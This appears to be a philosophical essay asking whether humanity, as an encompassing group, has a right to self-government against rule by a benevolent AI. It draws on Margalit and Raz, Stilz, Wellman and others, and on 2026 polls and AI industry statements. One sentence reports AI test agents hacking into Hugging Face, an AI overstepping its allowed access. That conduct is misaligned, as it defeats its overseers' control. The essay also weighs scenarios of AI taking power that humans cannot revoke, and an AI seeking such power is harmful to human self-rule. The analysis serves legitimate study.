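Williams's view finally diverges from Margalit and Raz's over the painless cure. If the visitors removed people's wish to govern themselves and gave them a new culture as rich as the old one, nobody would feel humiliated afterwards or lack worthwhile things to do. Margalit and Raz describe changing cultures as slow and painful, but the visitors' cure would avoid this. It is hard to see what objection would remain on grounds of well-being alone. Williams's resister would still object, because he is loyal to human beings as they are now. This extreme case is the only one in which the human claim to self-government depends on whether species loyalty is a reason or a prejudice.

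### The other animals

Margalit and Raz warn that pernicious groups have a weaker claim to protection because their culture rests on exploitation. The treatment of animals raises the question of whether this warning applies to humanity. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and raise many of them in conditions that would be criminal if the victims were human.

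As worded, Margalit and Raz's theory doesn't count harm to animals, because it refers to exploiting people and measures the costs of self-government in human well-being. But it also counts the exploitation of non-members, presumably because harm to an outsider is still harm, and a pig can be harmed. A defender of the theory who left animals out would need a reason, and it can't simply be that they aren't human, because the dispute is over whether that is a good reason. Robert Nozick made a similar argument against meat-eaters. If we may eat animals because we are cleverer than they are, visitors who were as much cleverer than us could eat us. Williams replied that this works only against people who defend meat-eating by the size of the gap in intelligence, since others may think that what matters is how little the animals themselves understand.

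If the warning does cover animals, it matters a great deal whether human culture depends on exploiting them. Ancient Sparta could not have continued in the same form without the forced labour of the helots. Humanity as a whole is not like that. Herders in Mongolia could hardly keep their way of life without livestock, but Jains have lived for more than two thousand years by rules against harming animals, and most of what people value in music, science, religion or family life would survive the end of factory farming. So the warning counts heavily against the practice and much less against humanity's standing as a group.

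In *The ethics of killing* (2002), McMahan blames species loyalty itself and compares it with nationalism, which often unites a people by teaching them to despise their neighbours, as happened in Yugoslavia. He thinks species loyalty makes us kinder to people with severe cognitive disabilities but dulls our concern for animals, and he judges it bad overall because far more animals suffer than disabled people benefit. The first effect supports the idea that species loyalty protects the vulnerable, but the second is less certain. People who would never hurt a dog eat pigs, and neither animal is human, so taste and habit must explain a good deal of how we treat animals. Still, almost nobody would tolerate farming humans for meat, and McMahan is surely right that the line between "us" and "them" makes the farming of pigs easier to ignore.

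Williams and his defenders don't use species loyalty to excuse cruelty. Williams notes that the word "humane" covers compassion for animals, and he grants that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". On this view, people can be loyal to humans and still support better treatment of animals, just as a good parent can favour her own children without stealing from the neighbours'.

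The visitors could say that they would treat the pigs better, and they might be right. Colonial powers made a similar argument. In the Brussels Act of 1890, European and other governments agreed to suppress the African slave trade, and listed the spread of colonial administration and military posts into the interior among the best means of doing so. The slave trade was evil, but ending it did not require Europeans to rule the continent for the next seventy years. An outsider who cared about pigs would have good reason to press humans to stop factory farming, but would need a further argument to justify governing humans.

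## If humanity were an encompassing group, would a right to self-government follow?

If humanity has all six features of an encompassing group, despite the doubts about its culture and about how much the word "human" tells people about one another, it is a candidate for the right to self-determination but may still lack it. Margalit and Raz acknowledge that social classes may have the features without having the right. They never return to classes by name, but one of their later conditions explains the exclusion, because it limits the right to groups that form a substantial majority in a territory. Miners, for example, live among shopkeepers, doctors and managers, so there is hardly anywhere they could govern as a class.

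### Territory, motive and harm

Humanity easily passes the test that miners fail, because humans make up the whole population of every inhabited country. Margalit and Raz set this test because they don't want a newly independent group to create a minority problem as large as the one it solves, and because they think the quality of people's lives depends most on the culture and surroundings of their own region.

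If AIs counted as inhabitants, humans could become a minority without their numbers falling, since a company can run a million copies of a model. Most Americans would probably oppose counting them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 adults in which 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. But whether to count AIs should depend on whether they have interests, and we can't learn that from a poll.

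Humanity's claim would also differ from a claim to secede, because no border could separate humans from an AI that governed the world. If Scotland left the United Kingdom, England would go on governing itself. But the AI would share every town with the people it governed, so humans would have to claim that it should govern nobody. Still, Margalit and Raz describe the right as settling whether a territory shall "become, or remain, a separate state", and humanity would need only to remain self-governing.

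A group must also want self-government for the right reasons, to protect its prosperity and self-respect. In July 1960, eleven days after the Congo became independent of Belgium, the province of Katanga declared its own independence with the support of a Belgian mining company. Margalit and Raz say that Katanga cannot claim the right to self-government in order to keep its uranium mines for itself. A dictator who opposed AI rule to keep his palaces would also have the wrong reason.

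Ordinary people's motives are harder to classify. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found that Americans were about as likely to want their government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Wanting to keep one's job seems different from the Katangan leaders' wish to keep their uranium, because careers are among the main things a culture gives people, and a lorry driver who keeps his job takes nothing from a machine that has no interests. If AIs did have interests, humans who kept all the world's wealth from them would look more like Katanga's leaders.

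The group must also be likely to respect the basic rights of the people in its territory. Since 2021 the Taliban have kept Afghan girls out of secondary school, and an AI administration might well let them back in. If every government's record counted against humanity as a whole, humanity would fail this condition today. But Margalit and Raz impose the condition on groups that want to found a state, and they don't say that existing states forfeit their independence by violating basic rights. Outsiders can also stop an atrocity and then leave, as Tanzanian troops did after driving Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979.

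Finally, the group's independence must not do grave damage to other countries. Margalit and Raz suggest precautions such as free-trade agreements, access to ports and demilitarised zones. Humanity has no neighbouring countries, so the others it might harm are animals, people not yet born and perhaps AIs. A nuclear war or an engineered epidemic could seriously harm future people. But the condition requires a dangerous group to take precautions, and humanity could do so by limiting its weapons and protecting any AI that had interests.

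The English may like belonging to Great Britain and not just to England, but Margalit and Raz think this gives them no claim to keep the Scots in it. By the same reasoning, people who would like to belong to a grander civilisation run by superintelligent AI have no claim to bring everyone else into it.

### Do people want to stay in charge?

Margalit and Raz also require that an overwhelming majority of the group want a state, and that the wish reflect deep and lasting feelings. Norwegians met this standard in August 1905, when they voted to end their union with Sweden by 368,208 to 184. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4 per cent voted for sovereignty, and even a narrow win would hardly have met the standard.

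No one has held a referendum on AI rule, but American pollsters asked several related questions in 2026.

| What American adults told pollsters in 2026 | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| It is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control | about 80% | AP-NORC |
| Humans should make all major decisions | 68% | Blue Rose |
| A future run by AI would be negative | 67% | Blue Rose |
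| They reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% | Blue Rose |
| They would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% | Blue Rose |
| They want no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% | Blue Rose |

Blue Rose's question about living in a world run by superintelligent AI comes closest to what Margalit and Raz would want to know, but its 59 per cent majority isn't overwhelming. The figure of about 80 per cent comes from a question about what the government should treat as important, and people can want AI under control for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the killer robots in *The Terminator*, but that his own main worry was self-driving trucks.

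Answers to such questions also change with the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle. But in every survey, more people had a negative view than a positive one. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) likewise found majorities of 55 to 77 per cent for that view in five polls with different wording. These results show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but not that they have a settled wish to be governed by humans.

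Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity, and other people seem less worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about it. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli 2026) reports a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries in which majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. But people can want a regulator and also be willing to let AI govern. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, about half of Europeans said they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, as did three-quarters of respondents in China. That survey was done before ChatGPT, and many respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians. Still, the answers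 vary so much that it is hard to call the wish for human government overwhelming or lasting.

The weak evidence matters less than it seems because of Margalit and Raz's reason for setting such a high standard. A group can leave a union by its own choice but can rejoin only if the others agree, so it should be very sure before it leaves. For humanity, handing over power is the step that is hard to undo. People can keep governing themselves and still give power to AI later, but they may never get it back from a superintelligent AI. The reasoning that requires an overwhelming majority for independence in Quebec would therefore require one for AI rule, and no survey has found anything close to that.

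### The argument among AI leaders

People at AI companies disagree about what should happen. According to Mills, some people at Anthropic are persuaded that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars. Once we have good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all.

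Margalit and Raz would reply that this tells us what the best decision is but doesn't settle who should make it. A city could have strong evidence that self-driving cars are safer, and its citizens would still be entitled to vote on whether to ban human drivers. The comparison is also incomplete, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and a large part of governing is choosing which goals to pursue.

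Amodei draws a similar distinction. In her follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software without human help. He had said earlier that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. This view is very close to the right to self-determination as Margalit and Raz understand it.

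It is hard to decide which tasks amount to governing. For Margalit and Raz, a self-governing group shapes its own social and economic environment through political decisions. Driving a car doesn't involve decisions of that kind. But in a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought made sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. An AI that decided how to distribute resources would be governing in Margalit and Raz's sense, even if nobody had voted to put it in office.

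Amodei's rivals say they disagree with him. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", it was a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All of these companies sell AI, so their statements are poor evidence of what anyone else wants.

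The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry has resigned itself to AI running companies and governments, believing this is inevitable rather than good. He said he despised this attitude. Teslo met an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was better than everybody dying. A person who expects to lose power has not agreed to give it up.

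Others in the field do favour AI rule. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the blogger Connor Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in the AI safety community support it. Even if her estimate is right, they would be a minority of a tiny and unusual group.

### Who could decide for humanity?

Margalit and Raz leave open how a group should exercise its right, beyond saying that a simple majority vote may not be enough. Deciding who belongs to the group would be easier for humanity than for a nation such as Quebec, where somebody has to decide who counts as a Quebecker before a vote, because a vote of all humanity would leave no human group out. Nobody has ever held such a vote. The United Nations comes closest to representing everybody, but in its General Assembly Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with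 more than 1.4 billion.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. They compare the race to build AI to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which each hunter would prefer a share of the stag but will chase a hare if he thinks the others are about to leave. They argue that a slowdown needs a way to check what everyone is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the companies can't reassure a rival government.

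If 1,000 members of such an assembly were chosen by lot, about 180 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 40 American. Unlike people answering a poll, they could spend months learning about AI before they answered. But Margalit and Raz want to know what a whole people has long felt, and after months with experts, the members may no longer feel what their neighbours feel. An assembly could show what people would think if they knew more, but it would need the backing of a worldwide vote before it could give up human government on everyone's behalf.

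Such a vote would raise another problem, because Icelanders and humans both form a substantial majority in Iceland and so both meet the territorial condition there. If most of humanity voted for AI rule and nearly all Icelanders voted against it, the two groups' decisions would conflict. Conversely, Estonians might want an AI to govern Estonia when the rest of the world did not. Margalit and Raz give no rule for such conflicts, because they did not imagine that one group with the right could be part of another. The most natural solution is to let each people refuse AI rule for itself, but accept it only if this does not endanger the others.

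The decision may also be made before any referendum on AI government, so the result of the vote may not matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know people don't want AI to take charge, but have no better plan. All the other approaches he has heard of seem to him either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, people who are entitled to decide whether AI governs them must also have a say in whether anybody builds an AI that could.

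### If there were a trustworthy judge

Margalit and Raz would have preferred an impartial tribunal to letting a group judge its own case. Suppose people now had good reason to trust an AI that could listen to everyone on Earth, had no stake in the outcome and never took bribes. On Margalit and Raz's reasoning, humanity should then let the AI decide whether humanity ought to govern itself. Its only remaining right would be to receive self-government if the AI found the case for it sound.

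Margalit and Raz also trust the group because its members are best placed to judge whether they will suffer without independence. But a tribunal could still make the decision. It could hear members as witnesses, and a good one would give great weight to what they told it about their own lives. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation because it is her body, even though her surgeon may know far better whether it will help. Margalit and Raz defend the right to self-government as a means to people's well-being, not as an entitlement of that kind, so a better means could replace it.

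Enforcement would be a practical obstacle, however. A court that rules against one country can rely on the soldiers of others. To enforce a ruling against all of humanity, an AI judge would need more power than all humans together, which would already make it their ruler. People would therefore have to give up self-government before the judge could rule on whether they should. A judge that only gave advice would avoid this difficulty, but then people would still decide for themselves.

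The judge would also have to decide between humans and an AI. A human judge would have a stake in the outcome, and many people would suspect an AI judge of having one too. Somebody would first have to decide that the AI was trustworthy, and if humans did that, they would again be judging their own case. The people who build AI don't think it has earned such trust yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote in November, as The Straits Times reports, that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely by itself. If an AI can't yet do that job safely without supervision, it isn't ready to rule on who should govern the world.

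### Does the theory reach this far?

A footnote in *National Self-Determination* may rule out applying the theory to AI at all. Margalit and Raz think it utopian, but possibly useful, to ask what principles would hold in a world with vast areas of empty, fertile land, since the answer may bring out the reasons for our own principles. They think it pointless, though, to speculate about a world with a different basic social and moral constitution, without nations, tribes and peoples that shape how people see themselves, because such social facts are part of what morality is made of. People in that world would have values, but "they are not ones for which we can claim any validity."

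A world with an AI government could be either kind. An AI that ran the tax offices and left Poles Polish would change who held power, but people would still understand themselves through their nations and religions. An AI that brought children up apart from any people, or that removed their attachments as Bernard Williams's visitors proposed to do, would change the facts on which Margalit and Raz rely. (They also assume a world of states, which a single AI government might abolish, but their argument depends much more on peoples than on states.)

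Despite the footnote, people can still ask now whether to hand over power, because they would be deciding in today's world, with their current values. But the footnote does weaken the argument that they should do so because later generations would be glad. If an AI changed social life so deeply that the theory no longer applied, the approval of later generations would not prove that we had chosen well. Defenders of human rule also couldn't cite the humiliation of later generations if those generations would not feel any.

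### An AI that governs better

Suppose an AI administration offers to run taxation, the courts, hospitals and defence in every country. Ten years of trials have shown that it does these things better than people. Courts decide cases in weeks, fewer children die, and no country that accepts it goes to war. People keep their languages, schools and religions, and the administration constantly asks them what they want. But once they accept it, nobody can dismiss it.

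Much of Margalit and Raz's case for self-government would not apply to an AI administration that did not persecute, despise or neglect anybody. They also conclude that a group may not insist on self-government at all costs. Nearly five million children under five die each year. If AI rule could save half of them, its opponents would have to explain why self-government mattered more than saving over two million children a year.

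But that comparison assumes the alternative is government as it is today. People could instead govern themselves and use the same AI as an adviser, and they would then lose only the benefits of the good advice they refused. Those benefits can be large. Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and most governments took decades to do much about it. Still, the case for AI rule rests only on the good advice people would refuse, which is a much smaller advantage than the difference between a good government and a bad one.

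Self-respect supports humanity's claim to self-government. An administration that ruled because people were worse at governing would remind them of it every day. A chess program doesn't give its opponents orders, so the fact that people don't feel humiliated by computers' superiority at chess doesn't show that they would feel the same about being ruled. If most people did feel humiliated, Margalit and Raz would count that as a serious harm, whether or not the feeling was justified. The feeling might fade, though, since people who had grown up under the administration could find it normal.

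The premise that people know their own good best is more complicated. This administration would ask people what they wanted, but nobody has lived under an AI government, so people cannot know beforehand whether they would feel at home under one. An independent observer might forecast that better. People would become the best judges only after trying one, and their knowledge would be of little use unless they could then dismiss the administration.

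The premise therefore supports a power to dismiss rulers more than it supports government by humans. Italian cities that hired a podestà from elsewhere usually appointed him for six months or a year and examined his conduct before letting him leave. An outsider ran the city, but the citizens still governed themselves in the relevant sense because they chose him and could replace him. An AI administration on the same terms would leave humanity's right to self-determination intact.

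Such terms might be hard to enforce. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A city whose citizens had forgotten how to run a court could not have sent its podestà home, whatever his contract said.

Humanity's claim to self-government would also weaken over time after a handover to AI. Some philosophers, including Allen Buchanan, argue that a group may break away from a state without its agreement only if the group has suffered serious injustice. On this view, if an AI had governed people fairly for fifty years, they would have no right to break away just because they wanted to. Margalit and Raz do not require injustice, but they recognise a separate right to recover territory taken by force, which they say holds only against a recent occupier. Today those who want AI to govern have to make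 the case for a change, because humanity is not trying to leave anything. Fifty years after a handover, people would have to make the case for governing themselves, even though they would know far better by then whether they wanted to.

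## Could humanity claim self-government without being an encompassing group?

Belgium is at best a doubtful encompassing group, since its Dutch-speakers and French-speakers go to different schools, watch different television and mostly vote for different parties. But nobody thinks that France may therefore annex it. If Belgium has a right to govern itself without being an encompassing group, humanity might have one too. Margalit and Raz could reply that an annexation would wrong the Flemings and the Walloons, each of whom may be an encompassing group, and that Belgium has no right beyond theirs. Similarly, another theory of self-determination might condemn rule by AI because it wronged individuals or existing peoples, and not because it wronged humanity as a group.

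### Who is the "self"?

The United Nations Charter and the two main human rights covenants of 1966 proclaim the self-determination of peoples, but none defines a people. Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, reports that governments long treated self-determination as little more than a right to be free of European colonial rule, until the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia provoked new thinking. He distinguishes liberal, democratic, communitarian, realist and cosmopolitan theories, and adds his own, which combines realist and cosmopolitan ideas. He counts Margalit and Raz as communitarians because they base the right on communities that shape who people are. The table applies his categories to an AI government that most people did not want but that treated everyone well. It shows two liberal theories separately.

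| Theory, as Freeman describes it | Who has a claim to self-government | Whom an unwanted but benevolent AI government would wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial liberal | Victims of serious and persistent human rights violations | Nobody |
| Voluntarist liberal | The people of any territory where most want to leave | Those it kept against their will |
| Democratic | The people, as the source of legitimate power | Everyone who lost a share in power |
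| Communitarian | Nations and similar communities | Those communities |
| Realist | Groups whose claims existing states could accept | Existing states, if it displaced them |
| Cosmopolitan | No group in general, since individuals' good comes first | Nobody, unless some people ended up worse off |

Only the communitarian theory makes a group's claim depend on a shared culture. The voluntarist theory, which the philosopher Harry Beran developed, requires little more than a majority in favor and respect for human rights, and it allows any part of the new state to leave in turn. If voters in every country used this right to reject AI rule, all humans would be free of it, but humanity as a group would not have exercised a right of its own.

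Patten (2015), in *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, sorts theories of self-determination by who the "self" is. On the statist conception, the self is the state, and others must not interfere with it. On the democratic conception, it is the state's citizens, who must also have institutions through which they shape their own affairs. On the nationalist conception, it is a people with its own culture and identity, which needs its own political unit. Margalit and Raz's view is closest to the nationalist conception.

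None of Patten's three selves is humanity, unless there is a world state. Under the statist conception, there is no objection if a government appoints an AI to run its own country, since no outsider has interfered. Under the democratic conception, that country's citizens would have grounds to object if they lost any meaningful part in politics.

Patten defends a moderate nationalism that might still support some self-government for humanity. He thinks devolution is fairer than Scottish independence because it gives a share of self-government both to people in Scotland who feel mainly Scottish and to those who feel mainly British. By the same reasoning, people who feel human above all might have a claim to some worldwide institutions that humans run. Patten would not call humanity a nation, because he thinks a nation needs a social environment partly isolated from other people's. But his underlying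 principle, that individuals should have a fair opportunity to pursue their attachments, doesn't depend on nationhood. The claim would belong to those individuals, and it would justify a share of power rather than a veto over everyone else.

A more direct challenge to Margalit and Raz is that they misunderstand why people demand self-government. De-Shalit (1996) argues in *National Self-Determination: Political, Not Cultural* that many liberal theorists mistake a political demand for a cultural one, and so offer remedies, such as autonomy, that do not meet it. When most of Ireland became independent in 1922, the great majority of its people already spoke English, and their nationalism was plainly about more than the survival of Gaelic. An AI administration that left every language, school and church alone would satisfy people who wanted only to protect their culture, but not people who wanted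 to govern themselves.

This criticism is only partly fair to Margalit and Raz, who also consider self-respect and let the group itself decide. But they value political power for what it protects, and de-Shalit argues that people may want the power itself. If he is right, a group without a common culture could still demand self-government, as long as its members wanted to govern together.

### Makers and takers

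Colonial rule is the closest historical parallel to government by a benevolent outsider. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) asks why it had to end. Atrocities are part of the answer. In King Leopold's Congo, officials held families hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and up to half the population died. But after 1919 the League of Nations supervised some colonies through a commission that required annual reports and publicised abuses. If such reforms had succeeded everywhere, a theory based only on human rights would give no grounds for objecting to colonial rule, yet Stilz believes that most people would still object. She argues that citizens are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them.

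Giving colonised people the vote would not have removed the objection either. Ireland elected members to the parliament in London for more than a century, and France extended the vote to all adults in Algeria in the 1950s, but people in both countries still wanted independence. Stilz imagines that France had annexed Libya in 2011 and given every Libyan the same rights as a French citizen. Even if a majority of French and Libyan voters together had approved the annexation, the French would have decided the result because they far outnumber the Libyans. So giving everyone an equal vote does not settle which people should be voting together.

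Her own answer is that people have an interest in living under institutions they can affirm as a joint project. A state exists partly because its citizens obey its laws, pay its taxes and help its police, and in a good state most of them do so willingly. She compares this to her university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she preferred. To have a claim to self-government, a group must have some institutions or a representative movement, be able to protect basic rights, and consist mostly of people who value governing together. The philosopher Margaret Moore's similar theory requires a shared political identity, the capacity to run institutions and a history of political cooperation.

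Stilz holds that a people comes into existence only through institutions that its members share and come to value, so Belgians can be a people without sharing a language. Humanity cannot currently be a people in this sense, although neither theory rules it out permanently. People have cooperated across the world to eradicate smallpox and deliver letters, but nobody pays a world tax or obeys a world parliament, and most people have no common political project to affirm. Rule by AI would therefore wrong Belgians, Indians and Canadians, each as a people, but would not also wrong humanity as a people.

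It is less obvious that AI rule would always be a wrong. Stilz argues in a later chapter, *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, that a people can govern itself through a monarch whom it considers wise, as long as his decisions are reasonable interpretations of commitments the people share and there is some way to withdraw his authority. Her theory gives no reason why an AI could not take the monarch's place. She suggests that rebellion might be a sufficient check in a simple society where leaders depend heavily on the people's cooperation. A king needs soldiers and tax collectors, who can refuse to serve him, but an AI with machines for clerks and police would need hardly anybody. People would also find it hard to see a state as their own creation if it would run just as well without them.

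An AI government might turn humanity into a people. British officials drew Nigeria's borders, and a Nigerian independence movement then formed within them. If everyone on Earth lived under one AI administration for several generations, they too might build a common movement against it and come to value working together. Losing self-government would then have led humanity to meet the conditions in Stilz's theory.

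### Having a say and doing the job

Daniel Philpott, an American political scientist, derives self-determination from the moral autonomy of individuals. Democracy extends that autonomy to politics, and a group that has its own government can give its members a greater say. The argument does not require a national culture, and Freeman considers it close to Beran's. By this argument, any AI government that gave people no vote would be wrong. But the complaint would belong to each individual rather than to humanity as a group. The argument also favours small units over large ones, because one vote among eight billion gives a person less influence than one among Iceland's few hundred thousand.

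Stilz doubts that a vote in a large electorate gives anybody much autonomy. If friends at dinner decide by majority what each will eat, nobody is freer than if everyone had ordered separately. She thinks a better reason for democracy is that denying people the vote marks them as inferior. This reason applies awkwardly to rule by AI, because if no human had a vote, no human would rank below another, although all would rank below the machine. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's version fits better, since he holds that each person has a view of justice that deserves to count. A ruler that listened to eight billion views and then decided for itself would still not let them count.

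Christopher Wellman, another American philosopher, argues that states may coerce people because they keep the peace and protect rights, which people could not manage on their own. He concludes that a group may leave an existing state if it is able and willing to perform these functions for itself and doesn't leave the rest of the state unable to perform them. The group's members need not share a religion, a language or even a long history.

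Wellman's theory has a good answer to the claim that AI should rule because it would rule better. Denmark has less corruption than Italy, but it has no right to govern Italians, because Italy performs a state's functions well enough. But the right would belong to Italy and other capable states rather than to humanity, since humanity has never performed those functions as one body and some states perform them very badly. These states could also lose the right. If new weapons became so dangerous that only an AI could keep the peace, human governments could no longer perform a state's functions, and under Wellman's theory they would have no claim to keep governing.

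### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle seems to support humanity's claim to self-government most directly, because it does not require people to already form a group. Stilz defines it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. AI rule would affect everyone, so under this principle everyone should have a say in whether to accept it.

Robert Nozick gave the standard counterexample to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Four men propose to a woman, and her choice will deeply affect all four, as well as any other women who hope to marry them. But she has a right to make it alone, and nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Stilz extends the point to groups. If the 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 could all vote on admissions, they would outnumber the students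 and staff and could admit themselves. If the Navajo Nation decides to teach its children in Navajo, English teachers may lose their jobs, but they have no right to vote on the decision.

A defender of the principle could reply that a woman has a right to choose her husband, but nobody has a right to hand over the world's governments. This is true, but it shows that the reply depends on some prior idea of rights. We would object to a company giving an AI power over Peru because Peru belongs to Peruvians, even if the change had little effect on their lives.

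The principle also doesn't single out humanity. Choosing a world government would affect pigs, people not yet born, and perhaps AIs, if they have interests. If an AI with interests ran as a million copies, it would be hard to explain why the copies should have no vote on whether to switch them off. At most, the principle implies that every human should be included, and under it a handover without a vote would wrong each person left out.

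Some people defend the principle as a way to reach fair decisions, and on that ground AI might do better than a vote. In Stilz's example, smoke from Peruvian factories drifts into Bolivia. If the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and go on polluting. An international commission that heard both sides might be fairer, even though it gave neither a vote. An impartial AI might fill that role well. But Stilz thinks a self-governing people has to submit to a global body only where basic justice for others requires it, so her argument would justify an AI that limited the smoke but not one that governed Peru.

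A narrower principle gives a say only to those whom a government coerces. No single government now coerces all humans, so on this view each state owes a vote only to those under its own laws. An AI that ruled the world would coerce everyone, and all humans would become a single electorate with a claim to take part in its decisions, but only once it took power.

### Could humanity be a demos?

Sceptics about world government often say that global democracy requires a global demos, a body of people able to rule themselves democratically. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, examines four things that a demos might be and finds that none of them makes the sceptics' case. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, focus less on who belongs to a demos than on what it must be able to do. They define it as a collection of people that could be organised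 democratically to act as a state does. It must be able to form consistent preferences and carry out decisions together, but it does not need a common culture or to be organised already.

Their example of inconsistent preferences concerns climate change. Suppose a third of humanity most prefers emissions cuts by all countries, then cuts by rich countries only, then no cuts. Another third prefers cuts by rich countries only, then no cuts, then cuts by all. The last third prefers no cuts, then cuts by all, then cuts by rich countries only. Two-thirds of people then prefer cuts by all to cuts by rich countries only, two-thirds prefer cuts by rich countries only to no cuts, and two-thirds prefer no cuts to cuts by all. Whichever option the world chose, a majority would prefer another.

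This cannot happen if everyone sees the options as lying along the same line and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. People can then disagree strongly about which option is best and still have a majority view, which will be the favourite of the person in the middle. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest measuring a group's unity by the largest share of its members whose preferences fit one line. In the climate example the share is two-thirds. With three options it can never be lower, because there is always an option that no more than a third of people rank last, and a line with that option in the middle fits everyone who doesn't rank it last.

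The choice about AI may produce a clearer majority. The options could be no superintelligent AI, human government with such an AI as adviser, and government by the AI. Most people would probably see these as ordered by how much power they give AI. Someone who thinks the middle arrangement would soon collapse might rank it last, since the collapse could be worse than either alternative. But if such people are a minority, humanity could still have a clear majority view.

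List and Koenig-Archibugi offer some evidence that worldwide agreement can grow. When governments began negotiating an international criminal court in the 1990s, some wanted a strong independent court, some wanted one under the UN Security Council, and others wanted a weak court or none. The three camps may have been as deadlocked as the three groups in the climate example. After several years of debate among officials, lawyers and campaigners, 120 states voted for a strong court in July 1998, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi credit much of the change to persuasion, because supporters of the strong court made little use of threats or rewards.

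They treat governments' positions as a rough substitute for public opinion, which they admit is imperfect. This also makes the agreement look broader than it was. The United States and China voted against the court and India abstained, and those three countries had about two-fifths of the world's people. The case shows that diplomats can reach agreement on one question, but it is weak evidence that eight billion people could act together as a state does.

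Even if humanity could function as a demos, it would not follow that it has a right to do so. List and Koenig-Archibugi do not argue that every group with this ability has a right to use it. France and Germany could probably govern themselves well as one country, but nobody wrongs a Franco-German people by keeping the two countries apart. To conclude that AI rule would wrong humanity, one would need the further premise that outsiders may not govern a group able to govern itself. Wellman's theory comes close to supplying this premise, at least for a group that is also willing to govern itself. With it, AI rule would wrong humanity as a group in its own right, provided that humanity has the ability.

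### Are we committed to acting as one?

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further and argues that humans are morally committed to becoming a collective agent. She starts from "species-being", an idea Karl Marx took from Ludwig Feuerbach. Other animals recognise their own kind, but only humans, she says, think of their whole species as "we". People ask whether we will ever cure cancer or reach other solar systems, and they find meaning in their own lives by adding something to the human story. This seems a fair description of many scientists and reformers, but it proves little by itself, since Tottenham supporters also say "we won" about matches they didn't play in, and their club has no right to self-government.

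Her more important argument comes from Kant's account of rights, in which a right is a claim that one may defend by force. A farmer who claims a field claims that others must keep off it. But they have no duty to do so unless they can be sure that she will keep off theirs, and only a common authority can give everyone this assurance. Until there is one, her right is "provisional", meaning that she may defend the field but nobody is yet obliged to respect her claim. By claiming the field, she therefore commits herself to supporting a state that would protect everyone's rights.

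Kant thought this state could not stop at a border. The Earth is round, so every piece of land is ultimately next to every other, and the farmer's claim holds against everybody on Earth. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who claims a right is committed to some sort of world government or federation, and so to humanity as a collective agent that can make and carry out decisions.

Many philosophers would reject the first step because they think a man's right not to be enslaved binds everyone, whether or not a state exists to enforce it. The last step is also questionable because treaties and courts might give people enough assurance without uniting them into one agent. Even if the whole argument is sound, it shows that humanity ought to become a collective agent, not that it already is one. Similarly, a woman who borrows money commits herself to having it when the loan is due, but that doesn't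 show she has it now. Korsgaard herself says that humanity is a collective agent "potentially at least".

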